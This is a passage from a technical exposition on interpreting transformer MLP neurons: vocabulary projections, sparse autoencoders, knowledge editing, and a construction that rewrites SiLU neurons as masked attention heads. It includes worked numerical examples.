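Together the two studies give a procedure that works on most models:

1. Pick a neuron and note its layer.
2. Run the model on a large sample of text and collect the positions where the neuron's activation is highest. For a SwiGLU unit, use the full product SiLU(x · g)(x · r), and collect the most negative values too.
3. Multiply w by W_U and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores.
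4. Compare the two lists. Check whether the tokens could plausibly come next in the collected texts, or at least share their topic.
5. Ablate the neuron: replace its activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measure how the logits change. Repeat this with random neurons from the same layer.

Here is step 3 for a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of four tokens, leaving out final normalisation for now. The neuron has w = (1, 2) and activation 0.5, and the residual vector is x = (−2, 1) before the neuron writes to it.

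| Token | Column of W_U | Score w · u | Logit before | Added by neuron | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| coffee | (1, 0.5) | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | (−1, −0.5) | −2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The neuron's list begins with "tea" and "coffee", so one might call it a hot-drinks neuron. It raises the probability of "tea" from 15 to 52 per cent and lowers that of "Monday" from 67 to 24 per cent. "Coffee" ends at only 9 per cent, despite its high score on the list, because its score in the stream was so low beforehand. The list shows what the neuron adds, which can differ a lot from what the model predicts.

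A negative activation reverses the list. This hardly matters for a GeLU neuron, whose activation never falls below about −0.17. But a SwiGLU unit can have an activation of −5, and at that value this unit would promote "Monday" and suppress both drinks.

The gains of the final normalisation can also change the list. If they are 1 and 0.25 in the example, the effective write vector is (1, 0.5), the score of "tea" falls to 1, and "coffee" moves into first place with 1.25. One should therefore fold the gains into W_U first and, with LayerNorm, also subtract the mean from w. One can skip dividing by the size of the stream, because this scales all the scores at a position by the same positive number, which preserves their order.

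The neuron's layer matters even more. Multiplying w by W_U measures only the direct path from the neuron to the output, but every later layer also reads what the neuron wrote. Geva and colleagues assumed that all layers use the same space as the output, and they called this assumption naive. The near-zero agreement in the lower half of their model suggests that the assumption often fails there. The 2022 annotators found themes in every layer, which is compatible with this result because a set of tokens can share a theme without predicting the next word.

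Ablating a neuron shows how much of its effect the direct path leaves out. For a neuron in the last layer, setting its activation a to zero changes each logit by −a s_t, apart from the effect of final normalisation. If the measured change for an earlier neuron is very different from this, the neuron acts mainly through later layers, and its token list is a poor guide to its role. The list may also be misleading if its theme covers only a handful of the top 30 tokens, if it is unrelated to the collected texts, or if ablating the neuron has no more effect than ablating random neurons.

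### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

A neuron in layer 5 of the Wikipedia model shows how step 2 can mislead. Most of its 25 strongest prefixes end in "press". A few, such as "Groening told the press", suggest that the neuron detects mentions of the news media, but others, such as "It requires players to press", are about buttons in video games. The neuron seems to detect the word "press" in both senses, which someone who read only three or four examples might have missed.

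Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs are a serious objection to reading an MLP layer as a memory, because their keys have no single description. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* treats linear layers trained by gradient descent as sums over their training data, which gives one reason to expect such keys. Plain gradient descent changes a key only by adding multiples of the inputs that the layer received during training. The final key is therefore its random starting value plus a weighted sum of those inputs, which need not share a topic.

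Researchers usually look for better units than individual neurons by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder is trained instead to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Both have the same form as an MLP layer, with a read vector and a write vector for each feature.

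In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether the learned features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. They scored both with the same benchmark on five models. The table gives four of the measures for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For the description score, a language model summarises the texts that activate a feature and then predicts where the feature will be active in new texts. Probing measures how well a few features identify properties such as sentiment. Absorption measures how far a simple concept is split over several features, and lower is better. The last column measures how well switching off features removes a misleading association, such as that between gender and profession.

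| Units | Description | Probing | Absorption | Removing associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| Ten most active neurons only | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Neurons of an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the learned features offer only a limited advantage. The scores support this, but the last row weakens the case for neurons. On description and probing, a trained model's neurons score only about 0.03 higher than an untrained model's, so these two measures may be too coarse to show whether a unit is meaningful. Keeping only the ten most active neurons improves the descriptions, but those ten explain just 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output.

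One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found a clear concept in 8 of the neurons and 9 of the autoencoder features, and no clear pattern in 36 and 35 respectively. This looks very different from the 2020 result, in which every neuron had a pattern, but both the models and the criteria differ. In 2020, a pattern in three of 25 texts was enough, whereas here the judge gave one verdict for each feature based on ten texts.

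The learned features also don't seem to be cleaned-up versions of individual neurons. For 66 per cent of the transcoder's features, no neuron's write vector had a cosine similarity to the feature above 0.3, and only about 3 per cent had a match above 0.9. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into their parts, or it may have found features that the layer doesn't use. The researchers say they can't tell from their analysis which explanation is right.

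### Do neurons keep their role when the format changes?

Earlier work found that models like Llama 3 do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a rough rule, such as a numerical range or a remainder. If a neuron's key represents a pattern such as "the answer lies between 100 and 200", the neuron should respond to that pattern whether the sum is written in symbols, words or code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* on three Llama 3 models, with the main results from the 8-billion-parameter one.

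For each format, they ranked the neurons in layers 16 and above by how much the answer's probability changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with one from a different problem. They then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. Keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer, and replacing all others in these layers with their average activations, kept performance on addition and subtraction close to the full model's. Replacing the shared neurons instead quickly damaged performance, while replacing equally large random sets had little effect. They left attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the late MLP part of the computation.

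When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from its activations. A simpler possible explanation is that the copied activations just carry the finished answer into the failed run, since by layer 19 a linear classifier can usually read the answer from the stream at the final position. In that case, the result would still show that the neurons write answers in a shared form, but we would learn less about how the model computes them.

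In the most direct test of roles, Naganna and colleagues sorted each shared neuron into one or more families of rules, separately for each format. On average, only 30.6 per cent of neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, ranging from 53.9 per cent for addition to 20.1 per cent for multiplication. The overlap between any two formats was higher, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method may create some of this overlap, because it classifies neurons partly by projecting them onto the vocabulary, and a neuron's write vector is the same in every format. So the formats largely share neurons, but a description based on one format is often incomplete for the others.

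### Does the memory hold facts?

The word "memory" can also suggest a stronger claim, that MLP layers store facts such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". In 2022 Dai and colleagues argued that a fact can be traced to two to five "knowledge neurons". Meng and colleagues located facts in the middle MLP layers and introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one W_out matrix.

ROME uses the terms "key" and "value" in a different sense. Its key is the vector h of all of a layer's activations at the last token of the subject, and its value is the layer's whole output at that token. To change the output by δ, ROME adds a rank-one matrix uᵀδ to W_out, with u chosen so that h · u = 1. The edit slightly changes the write vectors of many neurons and doesn't depend on any single neuron having a clear meaning.

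Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether such edits work best where the fact is stored. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's embeddings, then restores the original vectors at a few layers to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In the Space Needle example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at several different layers.

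Knowing where a fact was located helped very little in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits worked at least 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact, since editing another layer would probably have succeeded too.

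Hase and colleagues think causal tracing measures something different, namely where information about the fact appears during a run, and they don't conclude that the method is wrong. They also think an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their result removes one argument for the claim that MLP layers store facts but doesn't refute the claim.

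Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, challenged the claim more directly. They applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar and found one neuron in BERT linked to the singular words "this" and "that", and another linked to the plural "these" and "those". The search located grammatical number as easily as facts. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model chose.

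Niu and colleagues also argued that knowledge should survive rewording. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital, and a model that knows dentists treat toothaches should know that they treat tooth pain. The editing method ROME failed both kinds of test. They conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

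This is a strong objection to the word "knowledge" but a weaker one to the key-value reading. We shouldn't expect a memory searched by key to work in reverse. Storing "Rome" as the new value under "capital of Canada" creates no entry under "Rome". The 2020 study claimed only that keys match patterns in text and that values favour likely next words, which is close to what Niu and colleagues accept. Their results do show that a neuron's effect on one phrasing of a fact isn't enough to say that the neuron stores the fact.

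### A model built to fit the reading

Because the input to an ordinary MLP layer depends on the whole preceding text, researchers have to infer what a key matches from large collections of examples. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, consider this the main weakness of the memory reading and avoid it by changing the architecture. Their MLP layers never see the residual stream. Each one reads only the original token embeddings X₀, after a normalisation of its own:

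X_next = X + Attn(X) + MLP(X₀)

Each MLP layer then has only one possible input per vocabulary entry, about 128,000 in total, so one can compute every output in advance and store the layer as a table with one row per token. The memory reading becomes literally true because the token is the query and its row is the layer's output. When the researchers grouped tokens by how strongly they activated each key in the first layer, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places.

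They also scaled down the MLP outputs in a trained 1-billion-parameter model to see which tasks suffered. At half strength, accuracy fell by 70 per cent in relative terms on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, and by 39 per cent on the science questions of ARC-Easy. It fell by only 1 to 11 per cent on four tasks that the researchers classed as reasoning. They infer that MLP layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. Training models without any MLP layers can test this more directly. Some of the reasoning scores had little room to fall, which makes the comparison less clear. On Winogrande, which offers two options, the model scored 52 per cent at full strength, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

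MemoryLLM also predicts text less well than a conventional model, and the gap gives a rough idea of what context contributes to an MLP layer. With 737 million parameters and the same training, MemoryLLM reached a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for the conventional model. Many upper-layer neurons in the 2020 study seemed to respond to a phrase or a topic, which a table indexed by single tokens can't do. Jaiswal and colleagues closed most of the gap by moving about three eighths of the MLP weights into a second module that takes the residual stream as input.

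## Rewriting one neuron as an attention head

In the key-value reading, an MLP layer has the same general form as attention, but its activation function is not a softmax. Huben and Morris remove this last difference for a single SiLU neuron by rewriting the neuron as a masked softmax head (Theorem 3). The proof gives the head's matrices explicitly, so it is easy to check by hand.

### Building the head

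The neuron's gate is σ(x · r), a number between zero and one, so it could serve as an attention weight. If softmax has only two scores to compare, s and t, the first gets the weight

exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(t)) = σ(s − t)

A head therefore reproduces the gate if a position can attend to just two things whose scores differ by x · r. The construction has five steps.

1. Add a bias token, and give every vector in the stream one more coordinate to mark it. A text position becomes (x, 0). The bias token is (0, 1), with zeros in all the original coordinates.
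2. Mask the head so that each text position can attend only to itself and the bias token, and the bias token only to itself.
3. Put −r in the last column of W_QK, above a final zero, and zeros everywhere else. Then (x, 0) W_QK = (0, −x · r). The position's score for itself is the product of this vector with (x, 0), which is 0. Its score for the bias token is the product with (0, 1), which is −x · r.
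4. Apply softmax. The position gives itself the weight σ(x · r) and gives the bias token the rest, 1 − σ(x · r).
5. Put the matrix r w in the upper-left block of W_OV and zeros elsewhere. The position's own value is then (x · r) w, and the bias token's value is zero.

The weighted sum of the values is σ(x · r)(x · r) w, which is SiLU(x · r) w. The head adds zero at the bias token's own position, so the token is unchanged when the next head uses it.

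For example, let x = (1, 2), r = (1, 0.5) and w = (3, −1), so that x · r = 2. The two matrices are

W_QK: rows (0, 0, −1), (0, 0, −0.5), (0, 0, 0)

W_OV: rows (3, −1, 0), (1.5, −0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0)

The scores are 0 for the position itself and −2 for the bias token. Their exponentials are 1 and 0.135, so the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. W_OV maps (1, 2, 0) to (6, −2, 0), and multiplying by 0.881 gives about (5.28, −1.76, 0). Computing the neuron directly gives the same result, since SiLU(2) = 1.762 and 1.762 × (3, −1) = (5.28, −1.76).

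With x = (−1, 0), the pre-activation is −1, so the position attends to itself with a weight of only 0.269. Its value is (−3, 1), so the head adds (−0.81, 0.27). When the neuron is switched off, the head attends mostly to the bias token.

If the neuron has a bias c, we can append c to r and use a constant coordinate, as before. This coordinate must be 1 at text positions and 0 at the bias token, because otherwise the bias token's value would be c w instead of zero.

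Any softmax weight equals the sigmoid of the difference between its score and a threshold, where the threshold is the logarithm of the sum of the other scores' exponentials. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) uses this identity for a different purpose. In an ordinary head, the threshold depends on every other visible position. The mask is essential here because it leaves only the bias token, which makes the threshold −x · r.

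### From three attention layers to one

Huben's first version of the construction used three attention layers for each MLP layer, one for each of the MLP layer's three operations. It widened the residual stream by 4d scratch coordinates to hold the pre-activations. The first layer used heads in which each position attended only to itself, and wrote x W_in into the scratch coordinates. The second layer applied SiLU, using one head per scratch coordinate. The third layer again used heads in which each position attended only to itself. It multiplied the results by W_out, added the product to the original coordinates and cleared the scratch coordinates.

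The middle heads differed slightly from the one above because the scratch coordinate already held z and the skip connection kept it there. Each head only had to subtract the excess over zσ(z), so it gave its own position the weight 1 − σ(z) and the value −z. For z = 2, it added 0.119 × (−2) = −0.238, which left 1.762.

Huben then noticed that the first and third layers do no averaging. Their attention patterns are the identity matrix I, so by the rule for virtual heads, the three patterns combine to I A I = A. For neuron k, the three weight matrices multiply to W_in E_k W_out, where E_k is zero except for a one in the k-th diagonal entry. This product is r_k w_k, the output-value matrix of the single head.

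The pattern A still depends on the first layer's output, but that output is just the linear reading x · r, so we can put r directly into W_QK. The merged head has no stored z to correct, so it must write all of σ(z) z, and the weight on its own position changes from 1 − σ(z) to σ(z).

The merger also removes the scratch coordinates. GPT-3's residual vectors have 12,288 entries. The three-layer version needs 63,489 and the one-layer version needs 14,337. Nearly all of the extra coordinates that remain encode positions, so that each head can find its own position. The mask in Theorem 3 makes these unnecessary, leaving only the bias token's coordinate.

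### Which activation functions convert

Rescaling the two matrices extends the theorem to any function of the form a SiLU(bz). If we multiply W_QK by b and W_OV by ab, the head's output becomes ab z σ(bz) w, which is a SiLU(bz) w.

For GeLU, Huben and Morris use b = 1.702 and a = 1/1.702. Since ab = 1, W_OV stays the same and only the attention scores change. The error is |z| times the difference between Φ(z) and σ(1.702z), and it peaks at 0.0203 near z = 2.3 and z = −2.3. At z = 2.3, GeLU gives 2.275 and the head gives 2.255, a negligible difference for most purposes. At z = −2.3, the values are −0.025 and −0.045, so the same absolute error nearly doubles the output. The converted version is therefore unreliable for studying the small negative outputs of GeLU neurons.

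Errors of this size seem to do little harm to a model's predictions. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* replaces the activation functions of trained models with sigmoid gates, without retraining. Perplexity didn't change in two models that use SiLU, SmolLM-135M and TinyLlama-1.1B. In GPT-2, which uses GeLU, it rose by 0.22 per cent on text from Wikipedia, and adding a third term to the approximation removed the increase. The 0.22 per cent figure is only a rough guide to the effect of Huben and Morris's substitute, which has a single sigmoid.

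For ReLU, b = k and a = 1/k give a head that computes z σ(kz). As k grows, the sigmoid approaches a step from 0 to 1, at which each token attends entirely to either itself or the bias token. The largest error is 0.2785/k, or about 0.003 for k = 100. Huben and Morris's paper misprints the approximating function as SiLU(x)/x, which equals σ(x). The function with the stated error is SiLU(kx)/k.

Two older activation functions also convert exactly, which follows from their definitions and is not part of the theorem. The constant coordinate lets a head give text positions the same value w for every x. The table lists the scores and values for each function. In every row, the position's score for itself is 0.

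| Function | Score for the bias token | Value of the position | Value of the bias token | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | −z | z w | 0 | none |
| GeLU | −1.702z | z w | 0 | 0.0203 |
| ReLU | −kz | z w | 0 | 0.2785/k |
| Sigmoid | −z | w | 0 | none |
| Tanh | −2z | w | −w | none |

### Why SwiGLU units don't convert

No attention layer, however many heads it has, can exactly reproduce a SwiGLU unit, which writes SiLU(x · g)(x · r) w. This also follows from the definitions, because the two outputs grow at different rates.

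No fixed number of attention heads can match a SwiGLU unit at every input scale. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. If we multiply every text vector by a factor t, the text positions' values become t times as long, and the bias token's value stays the same. Once t is large, a head's output therefore grows at most in proportion to t, and so does the sum of any fixed number of heads. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two readings that both grow with t, so its activation can grow faster than that. If x · g = 2 and x · r = −3, its activation is about −5.3 at t = 1, −600 at t = 10 and −60,000 at t = 100.

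Adding more attention layers doesn't help, because each layer's output grows at most in proportion to its input, and so does the output of any fixed number of stacked layers. The same argument rules out GeGLU and the squared ReLU, which also grow quadratically.

*Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) suggests that this difference in growth explains why gated layers work well. With ReLU as the activation function, a plain MLP layer is piecewise linear and a gated one is piecewise quadratic. Doubling the number of parameters cuts a plain layer's approximation error to a quarter and a gated layer's to an eighth. If this explanation is right, the property that prevents the conversion also makes SwiGLU useful.

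The growth argument rules out a match on all possible inputs, but a trained layer receives only normalised vectors, which can't become arbitrarily long. On a bounded set of inputs, sums of SiLU neurons can approximate any continuous function, and each of those neurons converts to a head. A SwiGLU unit can therefore be converted approximately, but this takes several heads, and their read vectors need not be g or r. We would then be interpreting different parts from the ones the model learned.

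A second reading is not an obstacle in itself. The original gated linear unit, as *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) defines it, applies a sigmoid to one linear reading and multiplies the result by another:

σ(x · g)(x · r) w

This unit can be rewritten exactly as an attention head. The last column of W_QK becomes −g instead of −r, and W_OV is still r w. If x · g = 2 and x · r = −3, the position attends to itself with weight 0.881, and the head writes 0.881 × (−3) w = −2.64 w. A SwiGLU unit also multiplies this by x · g, which gives −5.28 w, and a softmax head cannot supply that extra factor.

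### The copying test for a neuron

The head in Theorem 3 has an internal dimension of one, so W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are all vectors. W_O is w with a zero appended, and W_K only picks out the bias token. W_Q and W_V are both r with a zero appended, as Huben and Morris point out, so the same vector is used to compute both the attention and the value.

We therefore learn nothing new about a SiLU neuron by studying W_QK and W_OV separately, although doing so is useful for an ordinary head. The two roles are separate again in the sigmoid-gated unit, where g sets the attention and r reads the value.

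The output-value matrix is more informative. Elhage and colleagues test whether a head copies by looking at the eigenvalues of W_E W_OV W_U, the matrix that relates attended tokens to predicted ones. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of tokens makes that same combination more likely. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of online notes, describes the copying score as the share of eigenvalues that are positive. This score doesn't depend on where the head attended in any particular text.

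A neuron's W_OV has rank one, so at most one of its eigenvalues differs from zero. Multiplying w by the matrix shows which one:

w (r w) = (w · r) w

The eigenvalue is r · w. The share of positive eigenvalues is not useful when there is only one, but the sign and size of r · w describe how the neuron's output affects its own reading. If the neuron's activation is a, adding its output a w to the stream changes that reading from z to z + a (r · w). The neuron therefore strengthens what it reads if r · w is positive and cancels it if r · w is negative.

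In the worked example, r · w = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the reading rises from 2 to 2 + 1.762 × 2.5 = 6.4. With w = (−1, 0) instead, r · w is −1 and the reading falls to 0.24, so the neuron removes most of what it responded to.

The test based on r · w stays within the residual stream. The exact counterpart of the test for heads also includes the vocabulary matrices and gives the eigenvalue w W_U W_E r. This eigenvalue is the sum, over all tokens, of how strongly the token's embedding activates the neuron times how much the neuron promotes that token. It can differ in sign from r · w. Using it assumes that the neuron reads raw embeddings and acts directly on the logits, so r · w is the better choice for neurons in the middle of a model.

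### Neurons that strengthen or cancel what they read

To compare neurons, researchers usually divide r · w by the lengths of both vectors, which gives their cosine similarity. Two random vectors with 3,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02, so values further from zero need an explanation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded this cosine, among other statistics, for GPT-2 and Pythia models while searching for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models.

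Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, made it the centre of their analysis and extended it to twelve models with SwiGLU or GeGLU, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. These units don't convert to heads, but the test still applies if we hold the gate fixed. The unit then changes its own linear reading from x · r to

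(x · r)(1 + SiLU(x · g)(r · w))

With a gate of 1.762, the reading grows by a factor of 1.88 if r · w is 0.5 and shrinks to 0.12 of its size if r · w is −0.5. A negative gate has the opposite effect, but only weakly, because negative gates are always small in magnitude.

Since w can also resemble g, Gerstner and Schütze sort the units into six classes, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of the cosine between g and w has no meaning by itself, because reversing both r and w flips this sign but leaves the unit's output unchanged.

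| Cosine of r and w | w also resembles g or −g | w is unrelated to g |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| In between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all units write along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80 per cent of these units belong to the conditional enrichment class, which strengthens x · r when a different direction, g, opens the gate. In all twelve models, the median cosine of r and w was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Few cosines came close to 1 or −1, so the units rarely amplify exactly what they read, and instead add something related to it, such as "Dublin" where the stream contains "Ireland".

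Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers add related concepts to the residual stream, and that the last layers remove whatever the next prediction doesn't need. Their evidence for this is limited. They classified the units from the weights alone, without ablating any. They took their detailed examples from the last layers of OLMo-7B and chose units that were likely to be interpretable.

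One of these examples also shows that a unit can do the opposite of what the sign of r · w suggests. The unit's weights put it in the depletion class, and the direction it depletes corresponds to the word "again". But after the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate is slightly negative, so the unit reinforces "again". An analyst who treated the gate as a ReLU would miss this behaviour.

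Plain GeLU models show a different pattern. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained models with up to 405 million parameters on web text. In the largest models, 83.2 per cent of neurons wrote against their own read direction, compared with half before training. Among the sixteen most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, 98.5 per cent did. For the read direction, they used the average gradient of the neuron's activation, including the effect of normalisation, instead of r. In their two larger model sizes, r · w had the same sign as their measure for 96 to 99 per cent of neurons.

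The order in which the two behaviours appear across the layers is also reversed. In the GeLU models, cancelling was strongest just before the middle of the network, and neurons that strengthen their input appeared mainly in the second half. Gerstner and Schütze had noticed the same contrast between their gated models and GPT-2, and concluded that findings about older models may not carry over to gated ones.

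The choice of measure may explain part of the contrast. Both groups studied OLMo-1B, a gated model. In its first layers, Oh and colleagues found that the weights alone suggest strengthening, but the average gradient shows that the layer's actual update does the opposite. They point out that a usually closed gate has a slightly negative average value, which reverses the sign. Both descriptions could then be right, because a unit might weakly cancel what it reads on most text and strengthen it on the few inputs that open the gate.

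To test whether training creates the pairing, Oh and colleagues randomly re-paired the read and write vectors of a trained model, leaving the vectors themselves unchanged. They then measured the symmetry of the layer's Jacobian, which depends on how the vectors are paired. The trained pairing scored higher than every random one, while the pairing in an untrained model looked no different from chance. They also shuffled the write vectors partway through training, then continued training. The write vectors turned towards directions that suited their new read vectors, and the read vectors hardly moved.

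Oh and colleagues' results also favour r · w over its vocabulary counterpart. Only about one neuron in twelve moved the next-token logits by more than a set threshold, and most of those were in the last quarter of the model. About seven in ten neurons had outputs that pointed against their own read vectors. These outputs had little direct effect on the logits, but neurons in later layers read them. The researchers don't know why training produces so many neurons that work against their own input.

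## Converting a whole transformer to attention heads

If every neuron has an equivalent attention head, one can replace all of a model's MLP layers with attention heads. Huben and Morris prove in Theorem 6 that this is possible for any transformer whose activation function is SiLU or a rescaled SiLU. The converted model computes the same function as the original, using the same trained weights in a new arrangement. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models without MLP layers from the start.

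### The four steps

1. Fold all biases into the weights with the help of a constant coordinate, and count that coordinate among the d.
2. Extend X by the bias token's row and the column that marks it, as in the single-neuron construction, so that an N × d matrix becomes (N + 1) × (d + 1).
3. Pad W_QK and W_OV of every original head with a row and a column of zeros. Extend the head's mask so that text positions can't attend to the bias token, and the bias token attends only to itself.
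4. Replace each MLP layer with an attention layer that has one head per neuron, using the construction of Theorem 3.

A model with L attention layers and L MLP layers becomes a model with 2L attention layers.

The mask in step 3 is easy to forget, but without it the zero padding would give the bias token a score of 0, which still counts in the softmax. The head in the first worked example had scores of ln 3 and 0, which gave weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Without the mask, the weights would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the head's output would fall from (3, 0) to (2.4, 0).

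With the mask in place, the converted toy block's stream starts with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The original head changes the two text rows to (5, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). Two heads in a second layer replace the two SiLU neurons. At position 2, one head gives the position's own value (0, 2, 0) a weight of 0.881, and the other gives the value (−1, 0, 0) a weight of 0.269. The row becomes (2.731, 2.762, 0), which matches the original block. The third row is still (0, 0, 1), so the next layer can use it.

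### Why the skip connections have to stay

None of these heads writes anything at the bias token, so the token keeps its value only because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Without skip connections, the bias token would be zero after the first layer. Every score in a converted neuron would then be 0, every gate would be 1/2, and the converted MLP layers would be linear. An extra head that copies the bias token would fix this particular problem.

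There is also a more general reason. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that deep stacks of attention layers with neither skip connections nor MLP layers tend to make all positions identical. To measure this, they subtract from X the single row that best approximates all of its rows, and take the size s of what is left. If s is zero, the rows are all the same and X has rank one at most. After L layers with H heads each, s is at most

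c^((3^L − 1)/2) · s₀^(3^L), with c = 4βH/√d_qk

Here s₀ is the starting value, d_qk is the heads' internal dimension, and β bounds the product of the norms of a head's query-key and output-value matrices, before the usual division by √d_qk. With c = 0.5 and s₀ = 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two and 0.0001 after three.

The powers of three come from how attention patterns depend on the input. Suppose every row is a common vector plus a small deviation. Any part of the scores that is the same for all attended positions has no effect on the softmax. The patterns of two positions therefore differ only through a product of two deviations, one in the query and one in the key. The heads' outputs differ only by this product times a third deviation, in the values. Halving the differences between positions therefore reduces the bound on the next layer's differences to an eighth.

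Skip connections prevent the collapse because they carry the original differences along a path that bypasses every head. Dong and colleagues prove only that infinitely many settings of the weights keep s from shrinking, and their example sets all the value matrices to zero. They leave finding a tight lower bound as an open problem. Their experiments are more informative. They ran BERT, Albert and XLNet, all trained, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, and each model collapsed quickly once they removed its skip connections.

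In theory, MLP layers also slow the collapse, since they can stretch the differences between positions. They didn't visibly help in these experiments, but the paper cautions that removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike any they had seen in training. LayerNorm does not help, according to the paper, because it only shifts and rescales. The paper's formula rescales the columns of X, whereas LayerNorm rescales its rows, but neither can make identical rows different.

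MLP layers still counteract a fault of attention when they are written as attention heads. A head that replaces a neuron never mixes text positions, because its mask limits each position to itself and the bias token. The theorem is about heads that can attend to every position, so it doesn't apply to these. The converted model also keeps its skip connections and has the same text vectors as the original at every layer, so its positions stay just as distinct.

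Dong and colleagues also measured how much paths of different lengths contribute. They trained small attention networks with skip connections to memorise labels, sort letters and find convex hulls, then computed predictions from paths of one length at a time. Predictions from paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while those from long paths did little better than guessing. This fits Elhage and colleagues' earlier finding that virtual heads contributed little in a two-layer model.

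### What LayerNorm does to the bias token

Huben and Morris state in their proof that the bias token passes through LayerNorm unchanged, but they don't derive this step. The following calculation checks it and is not a published result.

The bias token is (0, …, 0, 1), with d + 1 entries. Its mean is 1/(d + 1) and its standard deviation is √d/(d + 1), so with all gains at one and no bias,

LayerNorm(0, …, 0, 1) = (−1/√d, …, −1/√d, √d)

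With d = 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, the last entry is 27.7 and the others are −0.036. A gain of 1/√d on the last coordinate would bring its entry back to 1. The other entries should be zero so that the bias token's value is zero, but one can't set their gains to zero because the text positions use the same gains.

The text positions also change. LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), but it turns (3, 1, 0) into (1.34, −0.27, −1.07). The extra zero changes the mean and standard deviation by amounts that depend on x. LayerNorm also makes that zero nonzero, so the text position acquires some of the bias token's marker. These errors are much smaller at d = 768 than at d = 2, but the equivalence is no longer exact.

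RMSNorm is easier to repair because it subtracts no mean and leaves zeros at zero. Appending a zero to x multiplies its mean square by d/(d + 1), whatever x is. Multiplying the d original gains by √(d/(d + 1)) and the small constant ε by d/(d + 1) therefore restores the original output. The marker's gain should be √((1 + εd)/(d + 1)), or roughly 1/√(d + 1), to keep the marker at 1. For example, widened RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 0) into (1.643, 0.548, 0), and multiplying by √(2/3) gives (1.342, 0.447, 0), the same as RMSNorm of (3, 1) with a zero appended. It turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1.732), and a gain of 0.577 brings the last entry back to 1.

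The same repair works for a model with LayerNorm if we first center every embedding, every row of every W_OV, every write vector and any output biases by subtracting from each its own mean. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm differs from RMSNorm only by its learned bias β.

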